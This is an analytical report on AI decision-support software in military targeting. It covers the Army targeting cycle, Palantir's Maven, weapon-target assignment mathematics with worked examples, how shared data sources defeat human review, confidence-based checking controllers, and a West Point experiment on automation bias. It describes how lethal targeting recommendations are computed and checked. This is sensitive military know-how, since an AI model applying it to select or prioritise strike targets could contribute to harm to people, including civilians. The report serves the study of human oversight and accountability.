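# AI advice on which threats to engage and which units to use: error and accountability in military targeting

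## How a recommendation reaches the officer who decides

Military targeting means choosing what to attack, in what order and with what. The U.S. Army's *FM 3-60 Army Targeting* (2023) starts from the premise that in large-scale combat, targets far outnumber the means of finding and striking them. A staff therefore has to decide which enemy radar or rocket launcher matters most at a given hour, which of its own units can reach it, and whether that unit has the ammunition. The targeting chain, or kill chain, is the sequence from finding a possible target to deciding, striking and assessing the result.

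Armed forces now use software at many points of that chain. An AI decision support system (AI-DSS) analyses data and recommends actions to a human who decides. The US military's main AI-DSS for targeting is the Maven Smart System, made by the data company Palantir. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) reviews the American programme and reported uses in the Russia-Ukraine and Israel-Hamas wars.

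### The staff around the decision

The commander has the final say over targets and how much risk to accept, and can delegate that authority. So the officer who decides may be a general at a scheduled meeting, or a subordinate acting within guidance the general has already approved.

Fires is the military term for the use of artillery, missiles, aircraft and other weapons against targets, usually at a distance. The fires officer matches targets to weapons and coordinates their use. The US Army splits this job among several people. The fire support coordinator, the formation's senior artillery commander, advises the formation's overall commander and chairs the targeting working group, a regular meeting where staff sections agree on what to propose. Targeting officers help draft the target lists. A field artillery intelligence officer works among the intelligence analysts and passes on reports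 of anything that qualifies as a target.

The logistics officer keeps units supplied, and the supply of ammunition limits targeting. Logistics officers recommend controlled supply rates, which cap how much of a scarce munition units may use over a period, and the fires staff advises on who gets the critical rounds.

A target identified in an intelligence report must pass two checks before it is approved. Vetting tests whether the intelligence is accurate, meaning that the object is what it seems to be and does what the analysts think it does. Validation tests whether the target fits the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement. Vetting does not cover legality, so even if a program helps with vetting by correctly identifying a vehicle, the target must still be validated.

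### One launcher through the Army's cycle

The Army's targeting cycle has four functions: decide, detect, deliver and assess. A reader can follow one target, a BM-30 heavy rocket launcher, through the whole cycle in the manual's sample forms.

Deciding comes before anyone has found the launcher. Intelligence staff list high-value targets, meaning what the enemy commander needs to succeed. The staff then picks high-payoff targets from this list, meaning those whose loss would contribute significantly to the success of its own plan. An enemy bridging unit, for example, might be a high-value target but not a high-payoff one if the plan ends short of the river. Heavy rocket launchers come under the second priority in the sample list, behind air defences. Target selection standards set how recent and accurate a report must be. For a heavy rocket launcher, it must be no more than 30 minutes old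 and accurate to within 100 metres. The attack guidance matrix covers timing, weapon and effect. Its entry for the BM-30 calls for field artillery to engage as soon as a sensor acquires the launcher, and to neutralise it, which means putting it out of action for a specific period. The commander approves the target lists, the standards and the matrix.

Suppose a radar traces a salvo of rockets back to its launch point. The report goes to the field artillery intelligence officer, who checks whether the launcher is a high-payoff target, where it ranks, and whether the report meets the standards. A report that falls short describes only a suspected target, and the staff must confirm it before anyone fires, often by sending another sensor to look. The accuracy required depends on the weapon. In one example from the manual, cannon need an enemy battery's location to within 150 metres, while attack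 aircraft need it only to within a kilometre.

In the deliver function, the staff confirms that the planned weapon is still available, works out the type and number of rounds needed for the desired effect, and estimates the harm to civilians. According to the manual, a unit may have to decline because the system is unavailable at that time, the right munition is missing, or the target is out of range. For attacking the BM-30, a sample matrix lists a field artillery brigade's rocket launchers first and attack helicopters second.

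In the assessment after a strike, analysts estimate the physical damage, then whether the launcher can still do its job, then how its loss affects the enemy's artillery as a whole. They may recommend a second strike. Their findings inform the next round of decisions, so a launcher they wrongly judge to be out of action drops down the list while it continues to fire.

The US services use a different joint model for targets found too late to include in the plan: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. It begins with a search, whereas the Army's cycle begins with deciding what is worth searching for. The Army fits the joint steps inside its own detect, deliver and assess functions, and a late target still needs confirmation, validation and authorisation, only faster. Jesse Crifasi, a retired Army targeting specialist writing for the Modern War Institute, observes that programmes such as Project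 Maven largely follow the joint model, while brigades and divisions use the Army's. Such software tends to take the priority list as given, so if the list is wrong, faster detection means finding the wrong targets sooner.

### What the software hands over

Software can advise on five things in that story: what an object is, how important it is, which unit should engage it, which weapon that unit should use, and whether the unit has the supplies. Crifasi proposes decision trees and regression for setting priorities, pattern recognition for detection, optimisation for pairing weapons with targets, and clustering for damage estimates. This is an extrapolation from a naval study of the joint model, so it shows which methods might suit each function but not how well they work in the field. The officer receives a detection, a ranking, a pairing of unit and target, or a full course of action.

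Maven's computer-vision models mark possible targets in live satellite or drone video with a yellow box, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare* adds that the models attach a confidence score. The analyst can accept or reject the label and can switch to another sensor. But a launcher that the model misses gets no box, so the analyst has no label to review and the launcher looks like empty ground. A score of 0.9 means that nine in ten such labels are right only if somebody has checked the model against known cases in similar conditions. Even then, the score applies only to the kind of object, not to what the object is for or whether attacking it is lawful.

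A ranking orders targets by importance or threat. Staffs ranked targets long before they had software for it, and one aid in the Army manual, CARVER, shows how imprecise the scores can be. It scores a target from 1 to 5 on criticality, accessibility, recuperability (how long the enemy would need to replace or repair it), vulnerability, effect and recognisability. Under criticality, the scores 4, 3 and 1 all have the same description, "Loss would reduce mission performance". The effect score partly reflects harm to civilians. If a staff simply adds up the scores, a target with 5 for criticality and 1 for effect ties with a target that has 3 for both, other things being equal. A program that outputs a single target value, a number for the target's importance or the threat it poses, can hide the same trade-off.

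Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that Maven users can generate lists of targets by category, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank the targets by strategic importance. An officer can set aside or reorder targets on the list. Access to the weights, the numbers that set how much each factor counts, is more useful because one wrong weight can change every target's position.

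A pairing is a recommendation of which unit should engage a target, and usually with which weapon. Maven produces these with its AI Asset Tasking Recommender, according to Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets*. In the public demonstrations that CSIS describes, the user selects a detected target, sees the strike assets nearby, and compares them on time to strike, distance and fuel. The user makes the choice. But a list of options for one target does not show how each choice would affect the response to other targets. Sending the best-placed battery against one launcher may leave nothing for the next. Allocating units across all the targets is a separate mathematical problem, known as the weapon-target assignment problem.

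A course of action combines all of this into a plan for which units do what, when and with which weapons. According to Klare, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a Palantir conference in March 2026 that Maven generates such plans, down to attack vectors and munitions. The officer sees a finished proposal, perhaps beside alternatives, and can choose, amend or refuse it. This proposal is harder to check than a yellow box because a wrong label at the start carries through the ranking and pairing into a plan that looks coherent. In deliberate planning, Army staffs wargame each of their own courses of action against the enemy's most probable one before the commander approves any, but there may be no time for that with a fleeting target.

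### Advice, autonomy and the word "AI"

Once activated, an autonomous weapon system selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention, whereas with an AI decision support system (AI-DSS) a person still decides. The distinction is less clear in practice. Rozouvan's *Special Report*, an article for the defence publisher Janes, recounts a Palantir representative's example in which the software sends a message to an aircraft's fire control computer and the pilot need only confirm the engagement by releasing the missile. This still counts as decision support because the pilot can refuse, but a pilot who knows about the target mainly from that message has little basis for refusing. Nadibaidze and colleagues are wary of the word "support" for a related reason. It assumes that the software strengthens human judgement, when it may also weaken it.

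The term "AI" covers very different kinds of decision support system. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) traces these systems back to the 1970s, when programs relied on intricate decision trees, and argues that criticism of one type often does not apply to another. A rule-based program always gives the same answer to the same input, and goes wrong when a rule is faulty or an input is out of date. Nadibaidze and colleagues give the example of a formula that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed, which an officer could check by hand.

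A machine-learning classifier learns patterns from examples instead of following written rules. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University (CSET) warns that such systems tend to fail in settings that differ meaningfully from their training data. A large language model, which generates text from patterns in a large body of writing, can produce confident-sounding falsehoods and made-up justifications for them. It can also misinterpret military terms. Crifasi gives the example of an order to "destroy" a target, which in Army usage covers both the physical damage and how long the target stays out of action.

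Crifasi would exclude programs that cannot explain their output, because commanders must justify the necessity and proportionality of a strike. The same article recommends deep learning for detection, although deep networks are notoriously hard to explain. These positions may be compatible, because an analyst can often check a label on a video by looking at the video but has no similarly quick way to check a ranking.

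Officers can also misjudge how far to trust any of these programs. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. It can lead to errors of commission, in which someone acts on a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it, such as by striking a mislabelled truck. It can also lead to errors of omission, in which someone overlooks a problem because the machine raised no alarm, such as by missing a visible launcher because the program drew no box around it. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's output even when it is the better guide. A high acceptance rate does not by itself show automation bias, since an officer who accepts 95 of 100 recommendations may have caught the five bad ones.

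### Maven on one screen

Maven began in 2017 as Project Maven, a Pentagon effort that first applied AI to drone footage. Analysts had far more footage than they could watch. Google withdrew in 2018 after employee protests, and Palantir became the main industry partner. Defense One (2026) describes the present system as a set of sub-components, some of which serve functions such as command and control, target intelligence and damage assessment, while others are AI models for narrow jobs such as detecting objects in imagery.

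A shared map joins them. US Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to CSIS, whose account rests partly on unpublished Palantir documents. In one program, a user clicks on a detection, moves it into a targeting workflow, compares the candidates for the strike, orders it, and watches the result through the sensor feeds. US forces relied on this single-screen version in the 2026 war with Iran. Stanley said the same work used to take eight or nine systems, with people moving detections from one to the next by hand. Each transfer took time but also gave another person a chance to question the target, so a staff that removes the transfers has to put that check somewhere else.

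Language models, a later addition, let analysts ask questions in ordinary English, look for patterns across thousands of detections, and draft possible courses of action. Anthropic's Claude was the first model used this way. After a contract dispute in 2026, the Pentagon required its vendors to remove Claude from the products they use in Pentagon work.

Ammunition data is harder to get onto the screen. The Army's XVIII Airborne Corps developed Maven for fires through its Scarlet Dragon exercises, as CSET's *Building the Tech Coalition* recounts. Yet the U.S. Army's *From Reactive to Proactive* reports that the corps's own logistics planners had to keep contacting subordinate units and add up ammunition stocks by hand just in time for the targeting meetings. CSET's *Beyond Targeting*, which examines resupply to artillery units, finds that the main obstacle is getting access to data, not writing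 software. Much of the information exists only at individual units, in slides or in spreadsheets they designed themselves.

The Army is also trying machine learning for supply. Stars and Stripes (2025) reported that the Army's Quarterly Resupply Model produced 27,300 forecasts in an experiment and reached 74 per cent accuracy. Such forecasts help to plan deliveries, but a fires officer weighing a pairing needs to know how many rockets the battery has left now, and may still have to ask the logistics staff.

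## The mathematics of ranking threats and assigning units

The threat rankings and unit assignments on an officer's screen are calculated from numbers for how much each target matters and how likely each unit is to succeed against it. An algorithm uses these numbers to search for the allocation with the best expected result. The search was the hard part for decades, but solvers have improved so much that there is now more reason to doubt the numbers than the search.

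### How a target gets its value

Much of the published work on target values comes from air defence, where software ranks incoming aircraft and missiles by the threat they pose to a defended site. *A Novel Two-Staged Decision Support based Threat Evaluation and Weapon Assignment Algorithm* (2009) describes two kinds of model. Capability models rank a target by the damage it could do, using evidence such as its type, speed and weapons. Intent models use its heading, altitude and speed to estimate whether it will do that damage. *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making* (2025) uses a similar pair of terms, one for the intrinsic threat and one for context, such as closeness to a defended site or predicted time to impact. Estimates of intent are less reliable because, for example, an airliner approaching a nearby airport also descends towards the defended site.

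In attacks on ground targets, a target's priority also depends on the commander's plan. A rocket launcher that threatens nobody this morning may still be the top priority because it covers the road the division will use tonight. When the targeting working group drafts the priority list under *FM 3-60*, it also considers whether sensors can find and track a target and whether a weapon can reach it. A high place on the list may therefore mean "important" or "important and reachable". In the second case, a program that multiplies a value based on that ranking by a probability of success counts reachability twice.

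Suppose a staff scores each target from 0 to 10 for capability and for position, then takes a weighted average. Target A scores 10 on both. Target B scores 8 for capability and 4 for position. With equal weights, A is worth 10 and B is worth 6. If the staff gives position three-quarters of the weight, A stays at 10 and B drops to 5. A ranks first either way, so an officer who sees only the ranking sees no change. The best allocation of units can still change, because it depends on how much more A is worth than B, which the ranking does not show.

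A commander approves an order of priority and written guidance, but it is harder to say who turns these into numerical weights. It may be a targeting officer, or the developer whose settings the unit inherits. Under *FM 3-60*, staffs translate the desired effects into default values in their automated systems. A default stays in force until somebody changes it, but the values go out of date. In the manual's example, a railway bridge may matter less when there are few locomotives to use it.

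In *Roles of AI and Simulation for Military Decision Making*, Kerbusch, Keijser and Smit of TNO, a Dutch applied research organisation, argue that using an algorithm to prioritise targets makes the result easier to trace, because decision-makers must state their preferences explicitly as numerical weights. This is an improvement on a meeting that settles priorities by seniority or habit, but only if the commander, or someone answering to the commander, chooses the weights. Weights supplied with the software are also explicit, but they reflect somebody else's preferences.

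### Two units and two targets

Once targets have values, the staff must divide its units among them. The weapon-target assignment problem puts this as a minimisation:

minimise Σⱼ Vⱼ × Πᵢ (1 − pᵢⱼ)^xᵢⱼ

Here Vⱼ is the value of target j, and pᵢⱼ is the probability that unit i succeeds if it engages target j, so 1 − pᵢⱼ is the probability that the target survives that engagement. The decision xᵢⱼ is 1 if unit i engages target j and 0 if it does not. Any number to the power 0 is 1, so a unit that does not engage target j has no effect on the result for that target. Multiplying over all units (Πᵢ) gives the probability that target j survives everything sent against it. Adding up over all targets (Σⱼ) gives the expected total value of the targets that survive.

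The formula must include a limit on what the units can do. Pytlak, Kisiel and colleagues (2026), in *On Solving Large Scale Dynamic Weapon Target Assignment Problems*, require each weapon to engage exactly one target. *Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2026) instead maximises the expected damage and caps the use of each type of weapon at the number available. Maximising the value destroyed is equivalent to minimising the value that survives, since the total value is fixed.

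Take target A with a value of 10 and target B with a value of 6. Unit 1 succeeds with probability 0.7 against A and 0.5 against B. Unit 2 succeeds with probability 0.6 against A and 0.2 against B. Each possible combination leaves this much expected value:

| Units sent | Left at A | Left at B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 6 |
| Unit 1 only | 3 | 3 |
| Unit 2 only | 4 | 4.8 |
| Both | 1.2 | 2.4 |

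A plan takes one entry from each column and uses each unit once. Sending unit 1 to B and unit 2 to A leaves 4 + 3 = 7.0, which is the best result. Sending both to A leaves 7.2, sending unit 1 to A and unit 2 to B leaves 7.8, and sending both to B leaves 12.4. Unit 1 is the better unit against A, the more valuable target, but the best plan sends it to B because unit 2 is nearly as good against A and would be nearly useless against B.

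A natural shortcut is to pick the best single pairing first, then the next best given what is left, but this does not find the best plan. Unit 1 against A removes 7 points, more than any other pairing. A then has 3 points left, of which unit 2 would remove 1.8, whereas it would remove only 1.2 at B, so both units go to A. *Distributed Marginal Return* (Mammadov, Pearce and colleagues, 2026) calls this greedy method maximum marginal return and describes it as near-optimal and fast. Here its result is only about 3 per cent worse than the best, but it leaves no unit to fire at B, which the best plan does engage.

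Cruder methods score each pairing separately and add up the scores. In this example, they would count 7 + 6 = 13 points of damage from the two units to a target worth 10. Mammadov and colleagues criticize existing auction methods, in which units bid for targets, because these usually ignore how a second weapon's value depends on the first.

If B's value falls from 6 to 5, as it did when the staff changed its weights, sending both units to A becomes the best plan. It leaves 6.2, while the earlier winner leaves 6.5. The best plan changes when B's value drops below 5.6. An officer who knew that the recommendation depended on B being worth 6 and not 5.5 could ask the targeting officer a precise question, but a screen that shows only the winning plan leaves out that information.

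The multiplication also assumes that the units succeed or fail independently, so it overstates the benefit of a second unit when both rely on the same location report. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that the report has A in the wrong place and both units miss. If the probabilities of 0.7 and 0.6 already allow for that chance, A survives a double attack with probability 0.225, not 0.12, and the plan that sends both units to A leaves 8.25 instead of 7.2.

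### How far the solvers have come

Two units and two targets allow four plans, but twenty of each allow 20²⁰, or about 10²⁶, too many to check one by one. The problem is also NP-complete, which in practice means that no known method guarantees a quick, exact answer to every large case. Researchers therefore turned to approximations: the greedy method, genetic algorithms that combine good plans to produce better ones, and searches that imitate ant colonies or bird flocks.

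In the static version of the problem, the staff knows all the targets and weapons at the start. Results for this version no longer support Mammadov and colleagues, who still call exact methods impractical for large real-world problems. In 2007, *Exact and Heuristic Algorithms for the Weapon-Target Assignment Problem* reported exact solutions for up to 80 weapons and 80 targets, and almost optimal ones for up to 200 of each within a few seconds. Bertsimas and Paskov (2025), in *Solving Large‐Scale Weapon Target Assignment Problems in Seconds Using Branch‐Price‐And‐Cut*, solved problems with 10,000 targets and weapons on a laptop, and found exact solutions in seconds that had previously taken hours.

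The newer method chooses among "patterns" like the entries in the table above. Each pattern is a set of weapons sent against one target, with the surviving value calculated in advance. Choosing among patterns is a much easier kind of problem than multiplying probabilities during the search. But there can be too many patterns to consider them all, because M weapons can form 2ᴹ − 1 patterns against each target. The program therefore starts with a few good patterns and adds another only if it could improve the total.

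Pytlak and colleagues tested this method on large computer-generated cases, using an ordinary desktop computer. It took 22 seconds for 5,000 targets and 5,000 weapons, 184 seconds for 10,000 of each, and 1,169 seconds for 5,000 targets and 7,500 weapons. A surplus of weapons thus slowed the program more than doubling the number of both targets and weapons did, though few staffs in a large war will have that surplus.

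Approximate methods are still usually needed when the situation changes between shots. In the dynamic version, units fire, observe the results and fire again, so a good first move depends on every outcome that might follow. Pytlak and colleagues note that even approximate methods that plan for all these outcomes have taken several hours for 60 weapons and 60 targets. They instead solve the problem again at each stage for the remaining targets and weapons.

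Simulations compared three rounds of fire with a single allocation. With 400 weapons and 400 targets, observing the results between rounds roughly halved the total value of the surviving targets. About 40 targets survived either way, but they were worth less because the later shots went to the more valuable survivors. With 20 weapons against 80 targets, there was no clear gain, because every weapon already had an intact and valuable target. The Army assumes that targets far outnumber the means of striking them, so the second result may be more relevant.

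The simulation conditions behind both results also favored the software. The simulation added no new targets after the first round, and it always reported correctly whether a target had been destroyed. Real damage assessments are sometimes wrong, and each error would carry over into the next round's allocation.

The basic formula also has no penalty for using ammunition, so the solver uses every weapon it has. In the simulations, all the weapons were gone by the end, even when no targets were left. Pytlak and colleagues suggest adding a penalty for each weapon used, and Mammadov and colleagues include one. In the two-unit example, a penalty of between 2 and 7 points per shot would change the plan again: unit 1 would engage A and unit 2 would hold its fire. The penalty should reflect the logistics officer's judgement about scarce munitions, because omitting it amounts to assuming that resupply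 is certain.

### A correct answer to a false picture

The worked example can also show what happens when the data is wrong. In each row below, the program does the arithmetic correctly, recommends sending unit 1 to B and unit 2 to A, and predicts that 7.0 will remain.

| What is wrong | The truth | What the plan really leaves | Best plan on true data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | B is a civilian vehicle with no military value | 4.0 | Both to A: 1.2 |
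| Value | B is worth 5 | 6.5 | Both to A: 6.2 |
| Probability | Unit 1 has a 0.2 chance against B | 8.8 | Both to A: 7.2 |
| Supply | Unit 1 has no ammunition | 10.0 | Unit 2 to A: 10.0 |
| Supply | Unit 2 has no ammunition | 13.0 | Unit 1 to A: 9.0 |
| Objective | Every number is right, but civilians live beside B | 7.0 | Depends on how the staff counts the harm |

The identity error looks mild in the third column, where the remaining value is lower than predicted, because that column counts only military value. The plan wastes unit 1, leaves A more likely to survive, and has an even chance of destroying a civilian vehicle. After the strike, a damage report could truthfully record a hit on B and so seem to confirm the recommendation.

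A wrong value differs from the other errors because there may be no fact to check it against. Better imagery can show that B is a bus, but only someone who knows what the commander is trying to do can say whether B should have a value of 5. The staff therefore has to review the weights separately from the intelligence.

The probabilities come from tests and models of weapons under conditions that may differ from those of the actual engagement. In this example, the recommended plan stops being the best one if unit 1's chance against B is below about 0.47, just under the 0.5 that the program used. If the true chance is only slightly below 0.47, the recommended plan is almost as good as the best plan under the formula. If it is 0.2, the recommended plan is 1.6 points worse.

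The two supply errors do different damage. If unit 1 is empty, unit 2 is already assigned to the more valuable target, so reassigning it would not help. But the officer does not know that nobody is engaging B, and so does not know to ask another formation for help. If unit 2 is empty, the only working unit fires at the lesser target and the more valuable one goes untouched. In *Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure Protection*, stale stock figures would enter through the cap on available weapons. The solver treats that cap as fixed, so outdated figures can make an impossible plan look feasible.

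Fires staffs seem to know this problem from their existing tools. The Advanced Field Artillery Tactical Data System, the US Army's fire support software, can check whether a mission breaks the rules that keep fire away from friendly troops and protected sites. Lowrance, Harris and Pfaff write in *Expediting the Targeting Process Responsibly using Artificial Intelligence* that leaders typically still confirm with airspace managers and others before authorising a mission, probably because they doubt that the system is up to date. Confirming takes time, but it gives leaders a second source of information.

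In the last row the data is right, but the formula has no term for people near the target, so sparing them does not raise a plan's score. A developer could add a penalty for expected civilian harm, and any penalty above 0.2 points for engaging B would make sending both units to A the better plan. The cost term that Mammadov and colleagues use would not do this, because it depends on the weapon and not on the target. A high enough target value can always outweigh a penalty, so a developer could instead bar the pairing outright, whatever the target's value. Choosing between a penalty and a bar is a legal and moral decision, and it may be made in a line of code that the fires officer never sees.

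Sending both units to A, the plan that lost by 0.2 points, does at least as well as the recommended plan in every row with a factual error. With unit 2 out of ammunition, it leaves 9.0 points and the recommended plan leaves 13.0. This is partly because most of the errors chosen concern B. If A were a decoy, the recommended plan would leave 3.0 and sending both units to A would leave 6.0. Still, Kerbusch and colleagues point out that the "best" assignment may mean the one with the greatest effect, or the safest, the most robust or the most flexible. A staff that distrusts its data on B has good reason to send both units to A despite the slightly worse score.

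Kerbusch and colleagues also expect optimisation to produce plans that work but look counterintuitive to a human analyst. The example supports this, because sending the stronger unit to the weaker target is best when the data is right. But a wrong value for B would produce the same recommendation. An officer looking at a strange recommendation cannot tell from it alone whether the plan is good or the data is wrong.

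### When reviewers share the machine's source

The usual safeguard is to have people check the recommendations. How much this helps depends on what information they check against. Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 20 are wrong, and reviewers working from independent information catch 70 per cent of the errors. They would catch 14 and miss 6. The 70 per cent is assumed for illustration, and people inclined to trust the machine may catch fewer.

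Now suppose that 15 of the 20 errors come from a single out-of-date database, which the reviewers also consult. They miss all 15 because the database matches the recommendations. They still catch 70 per cent of the other 5, or 3.5 on average, so about 16.5 errors remain. The reviewers work as diligently as before but now catch 17.5 per cent of the errors.

Adding reviewers helps little unless they have separate information. If a second reviewer has separate information and also catches 70 per cent, the 6 remaining errors fall to 1.8. If the second reviewer uses the same database, the 16.5 errors fall only to 15.45, and adding more such reviewers cannot bring the total below 15. One person with recent imagery who catches just half of the database errors would cut the 16.5 to about 9.

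The calculation is a worst case in one respect, because it assumes that reviewers catch none of the shared errors. Some reviewers might notice that an entry is old or that a building looks wrong for its supposed purpose. If they caught 20 per cent of the database errors, 13.5 errors would remain, still more than twice as many as under independent review.

Acceptance rates would not warn a commander that review was failing. If the reviewers never reject a sound recommendation, they approve 98.6 per cent of all recommendations when their information is independent and about 99.7 per cent when it is shared, so the failing review looks better on record. Agreement between reviewers misleads in the same way, because people who read the same false entry will agree with each other as well as with the machine.

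Careful review also blocks some sound recommendations. If reviewers wrongly reject 5 per cent of the 980 sound ones, they turn down 49 to catch 14 errors. When some of those 49 are for strikes on launchers firing at the reviewers' own side, commanders will feel pressure to check less.

### A controller that decides how much to check

Writing for the US Army War College, Lowrance, Harris and Pfaff predict that satellites and image-recognition models will produce thousands of possible targets, all waiting in a queue for an analyst. They propose a controller that determines which steps a person must verify for each target.

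The controller's two inputs are the model's confidence in its detection, from 0 to 100, and the commander's tolerance for risk, which the commander sets with a dial. The controller classes each input as low, moderate or high and has one rule for each of the nine combinations. The rules call for the most human involvement when confidence and tolerance are both low, and the least when both are high.

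The design uses fuzzy logic, in which a value can belong partly to two categories, so that a one-point change does not flip the outcome. In the paper's example, a tolerance of 33 counts as half low and half moderate, and a confidence of 66 as half moderate and half high. Four rules apply at once, each with a weight of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The controller averages their outputs, which are 0 for minimum checking, 0.5 for moderate and 1 for maximum. If the four outputs were 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1, the average would be 0.5. An average below 0.25 means minimum checking, one above 0.75 means maximum, and anything between means moderate.

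With maximum checking, a person verifies the output of each step before the target goes to the next step. With minimum checking, software carries out every step except the last. Moderate checking works like minimum checking, except that a person steps in if the model's confidence or the estimated risk of unintended harm does not meet a strict threshold. In all three cases, a human officer makes the final decision to fire.

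Unlike one fixed rule for every target, this lets a commander demand more checks in a crowded city and fewer in open country, and it puts the choice on record. To catch targets that the model misses, Lowrance and colleagues want analysts to spot-check raw imagery without prompts from the software. They report no trial of the controller and leave experiments to future work.

The scheme depends on calibration, which means that the scores have to match how often the detections are right. Lowrance and colleagues take the scores from softmax, a function that turns a network's raw outputs into positive numbers that add up to 1. They treat these numbers as probabilities, but adding up to 1 does not make them accurate. If the raw outputs are 2 for "launcher" and 0 for "lorry", softmax gives a confidence of 0.88 that the object is a launcher. Doubling both raw outputs raises the confidence to 0.98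 without changing the label. Two networks can therefore choose the same labels and make the same mistakes while one gives much higher confidence scores.

The assumption is most likely to fail in a case the paper itself describes, where a model trained on summer images of exposed vehicles makes mistakes on partly hidden vehicles in winter. The model's confidence scores may not fall when its accuracy does. If the scores are well calibrated, about 50 of every 1,000 detections scored 0.95 are wrong. If the model is right only 70 per cent of the time in the new conditions, 300 are wrong, but the controller still receives a score of 0.95 and requires no more checking than before. Moderate checking offers little protection because the same confidence score is one of its triggers. The final officer reviews information and recommendations that the software has assembled, so the problem of the shared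 source arises again.

A staff can test calibration by grouping past detections by score and counting how many in each group proved correct. It has to do this separately for each sensor, season and type of terrain, and it needs a reliable way to establish what each object was. To be 95 per cent confident that the error rate in a high-scoring group is below 1 per cent, the staff would need about 300 verified detections with no errors. Until it has that many for the current conditions, it is safer to review high-scoring targets sooner but check them just as thoroughly as before.

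Because the dial has a single setting, a commander cannot use it to accept more risk to the mission without also accepting more risk to civilians. Lowrance and colleagues expect commanders to be cautious near civilians and bolder when friendly troops are about to be overrun, but both situations can occur at once in a town under attack.

Even perfect calibration would address only some of the errors in the first row of the table. A model can correctly assign 99 per cent confidence to the label "warehouse" when the file on who uses the building is years old. The controller can take more inputs, and the paper already suggests one, the likelihood of harm to civilians and friendly troops. Adding the age of the supporting record and the number of independent sources behind it would help, because a high-confidence label attached to an old file would then still go to a person.

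## Experiments and surveys on people who receive recommendations

The calculation above assumed that reviewers catch 70 per cent of the errors they have the information to catch. Researchers can measure how well people catch errors by giving them advice that is sometimes wrong and recording whether they follow it. Few such experiments involve serving officers. The experiments with tasks most like assigning units are older and relied largely on students. The main recent one involved future officers but asked them to identify aircraft rather than assign units.

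### Cadets and civilians identify aircraft

In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point completed a survey experiment on taking advice from machines and people. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) compares them with 702 civilians who did the same task in 2022. The civilians came from nine countries, had attended university and were no older than 25. The cadets were all recruited from a compulsory course, so the sample was not limited to engineering students. About 45 per cent of those invited took part, in return for a small amount of course credit.

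Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. They compared the taper of its wings, the shape of its wing tips and the shape of its tail with a guide. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did five easier rounds and five harder ones. They had 10 or 7 seconds, and something obscured part of the aircraft. In the harder rounds, one of the three features could be completely hidden.

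After giving a first answer, participants received a message with advice from a supposed team member, either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The message described this adviser as either extensively tested and trained for the conditions or still undergoing testing and training. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right, which made eight combinations of adviser, training and accuracy. Participants then saw their first answer again and could keep or change it. In a ninth condition, they received no advice and their first answer stood.

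| | Civilians | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in the practice rounds | 52% | 77% |
| Changed the answer after advice | 23% | 14% |
| Followed wrong AI advice in the easier rounds | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Average trust in AI, on a scale from 0 to 1 | 0.59 | 0.61 |

The paper also gives lower switching rates, 11.6 per cent for civilians and 6.5 per cent for cadets, without explaining why they differ from the 23 and 14 per cent. Civilians switched more often than cadets on both sets of figures. The breakdown by type of adviser uses the lower rates. Cadets switched in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the adviser was described as well tested and in 4.6 per cent when it was described as still in testing. They switched about as often for an AI adviser as for a human one (6.5 against 6.1 per cent). Civilians' switching rates hardly changed with either description.

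Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign that cadets base their trust on evidence of testing, which would be a good habit for a fires officer. But the researchers set the accuracy of the advice independently of the description, so the "extensively tested" adviser was right no more often than the other one. The cadets had no way of knowing that the label was uninformative, and an officer who receives new software with a statement that it has passed its tests may be in the same position.

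The researchers measured automation bias only in the easier rounds with AI advice, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice. When the advice was wrong, cadets followed it an estimated 8.3 per cent of the time (95 per cent confidence interval 4.4 to 12.1) and civilians 18.2 per cent (15.0 to 21.3). These estimates adjust for age, sex, practice scores, background in AI and attitudes to AI. The paper's raw figures, 3.9 and 9.0 per cent, are lower because they are shares of all easier rounds with AI advice, including those where the advice was right.

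Even the 8.3 per cent understates the share of the AI's errors that got past the cadets. "Following" meant switching to the AI's answer, so the figure leaves out cadets who misidentified the aircraft and then received the same wrong answer from the AI. Cadets were wrong in 23 per cent of practice rounds. If their initial answers in the easier rounds were about as accurate, wrong AI advice would have ended in a wrong final answer about 31 per cent of the time. The remaining 69 per cent is coincidentally close to the 70 per cent detection rate assumed earlier, but the cadets' task was much simpler than reviewing a strike.

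The results for correct advice are harder to use, because they give no good estimate of how often cadets refuse it. Kahn and colleagues report that algorithm aversion was equally common in both groups, at 45.1 per cent of easier rounds with AI advice for civilians and 44.4 per cent for cadets, and much more common than automation bias. These figures seem to include people who had no reason to switch because their first answer already matched the AI's. With 702 civilians, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine combinations, there should be about 1,560 such rounds. The paper analyses 1,592, so it cannot have left out the rounds in which the person and the AI already agreed. About half of the 1,592, or roughly 800, should have carried correct advice. Civilians kept their first answer in 718 of those, so many of their first answers must have been right already.

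Switching to a wrong answer can also be reasonable. When a question has only two possible answers and two judges who work independently disagree, the one who is right more often is more likely to be correct. Suppose a cadet is right 77 per cent of the time and believes that the AI is right 90 per cent of the time. If they disagree, the chance that the AI is right is 0.9 × 0.23 / (0.9 × 0.23 + 0.1 × 0.77), or about 73 per cent. A cadet who believed the message about extensive testing might sensibly switch, and the researchers would record automation bias whenever the advice was wrong.

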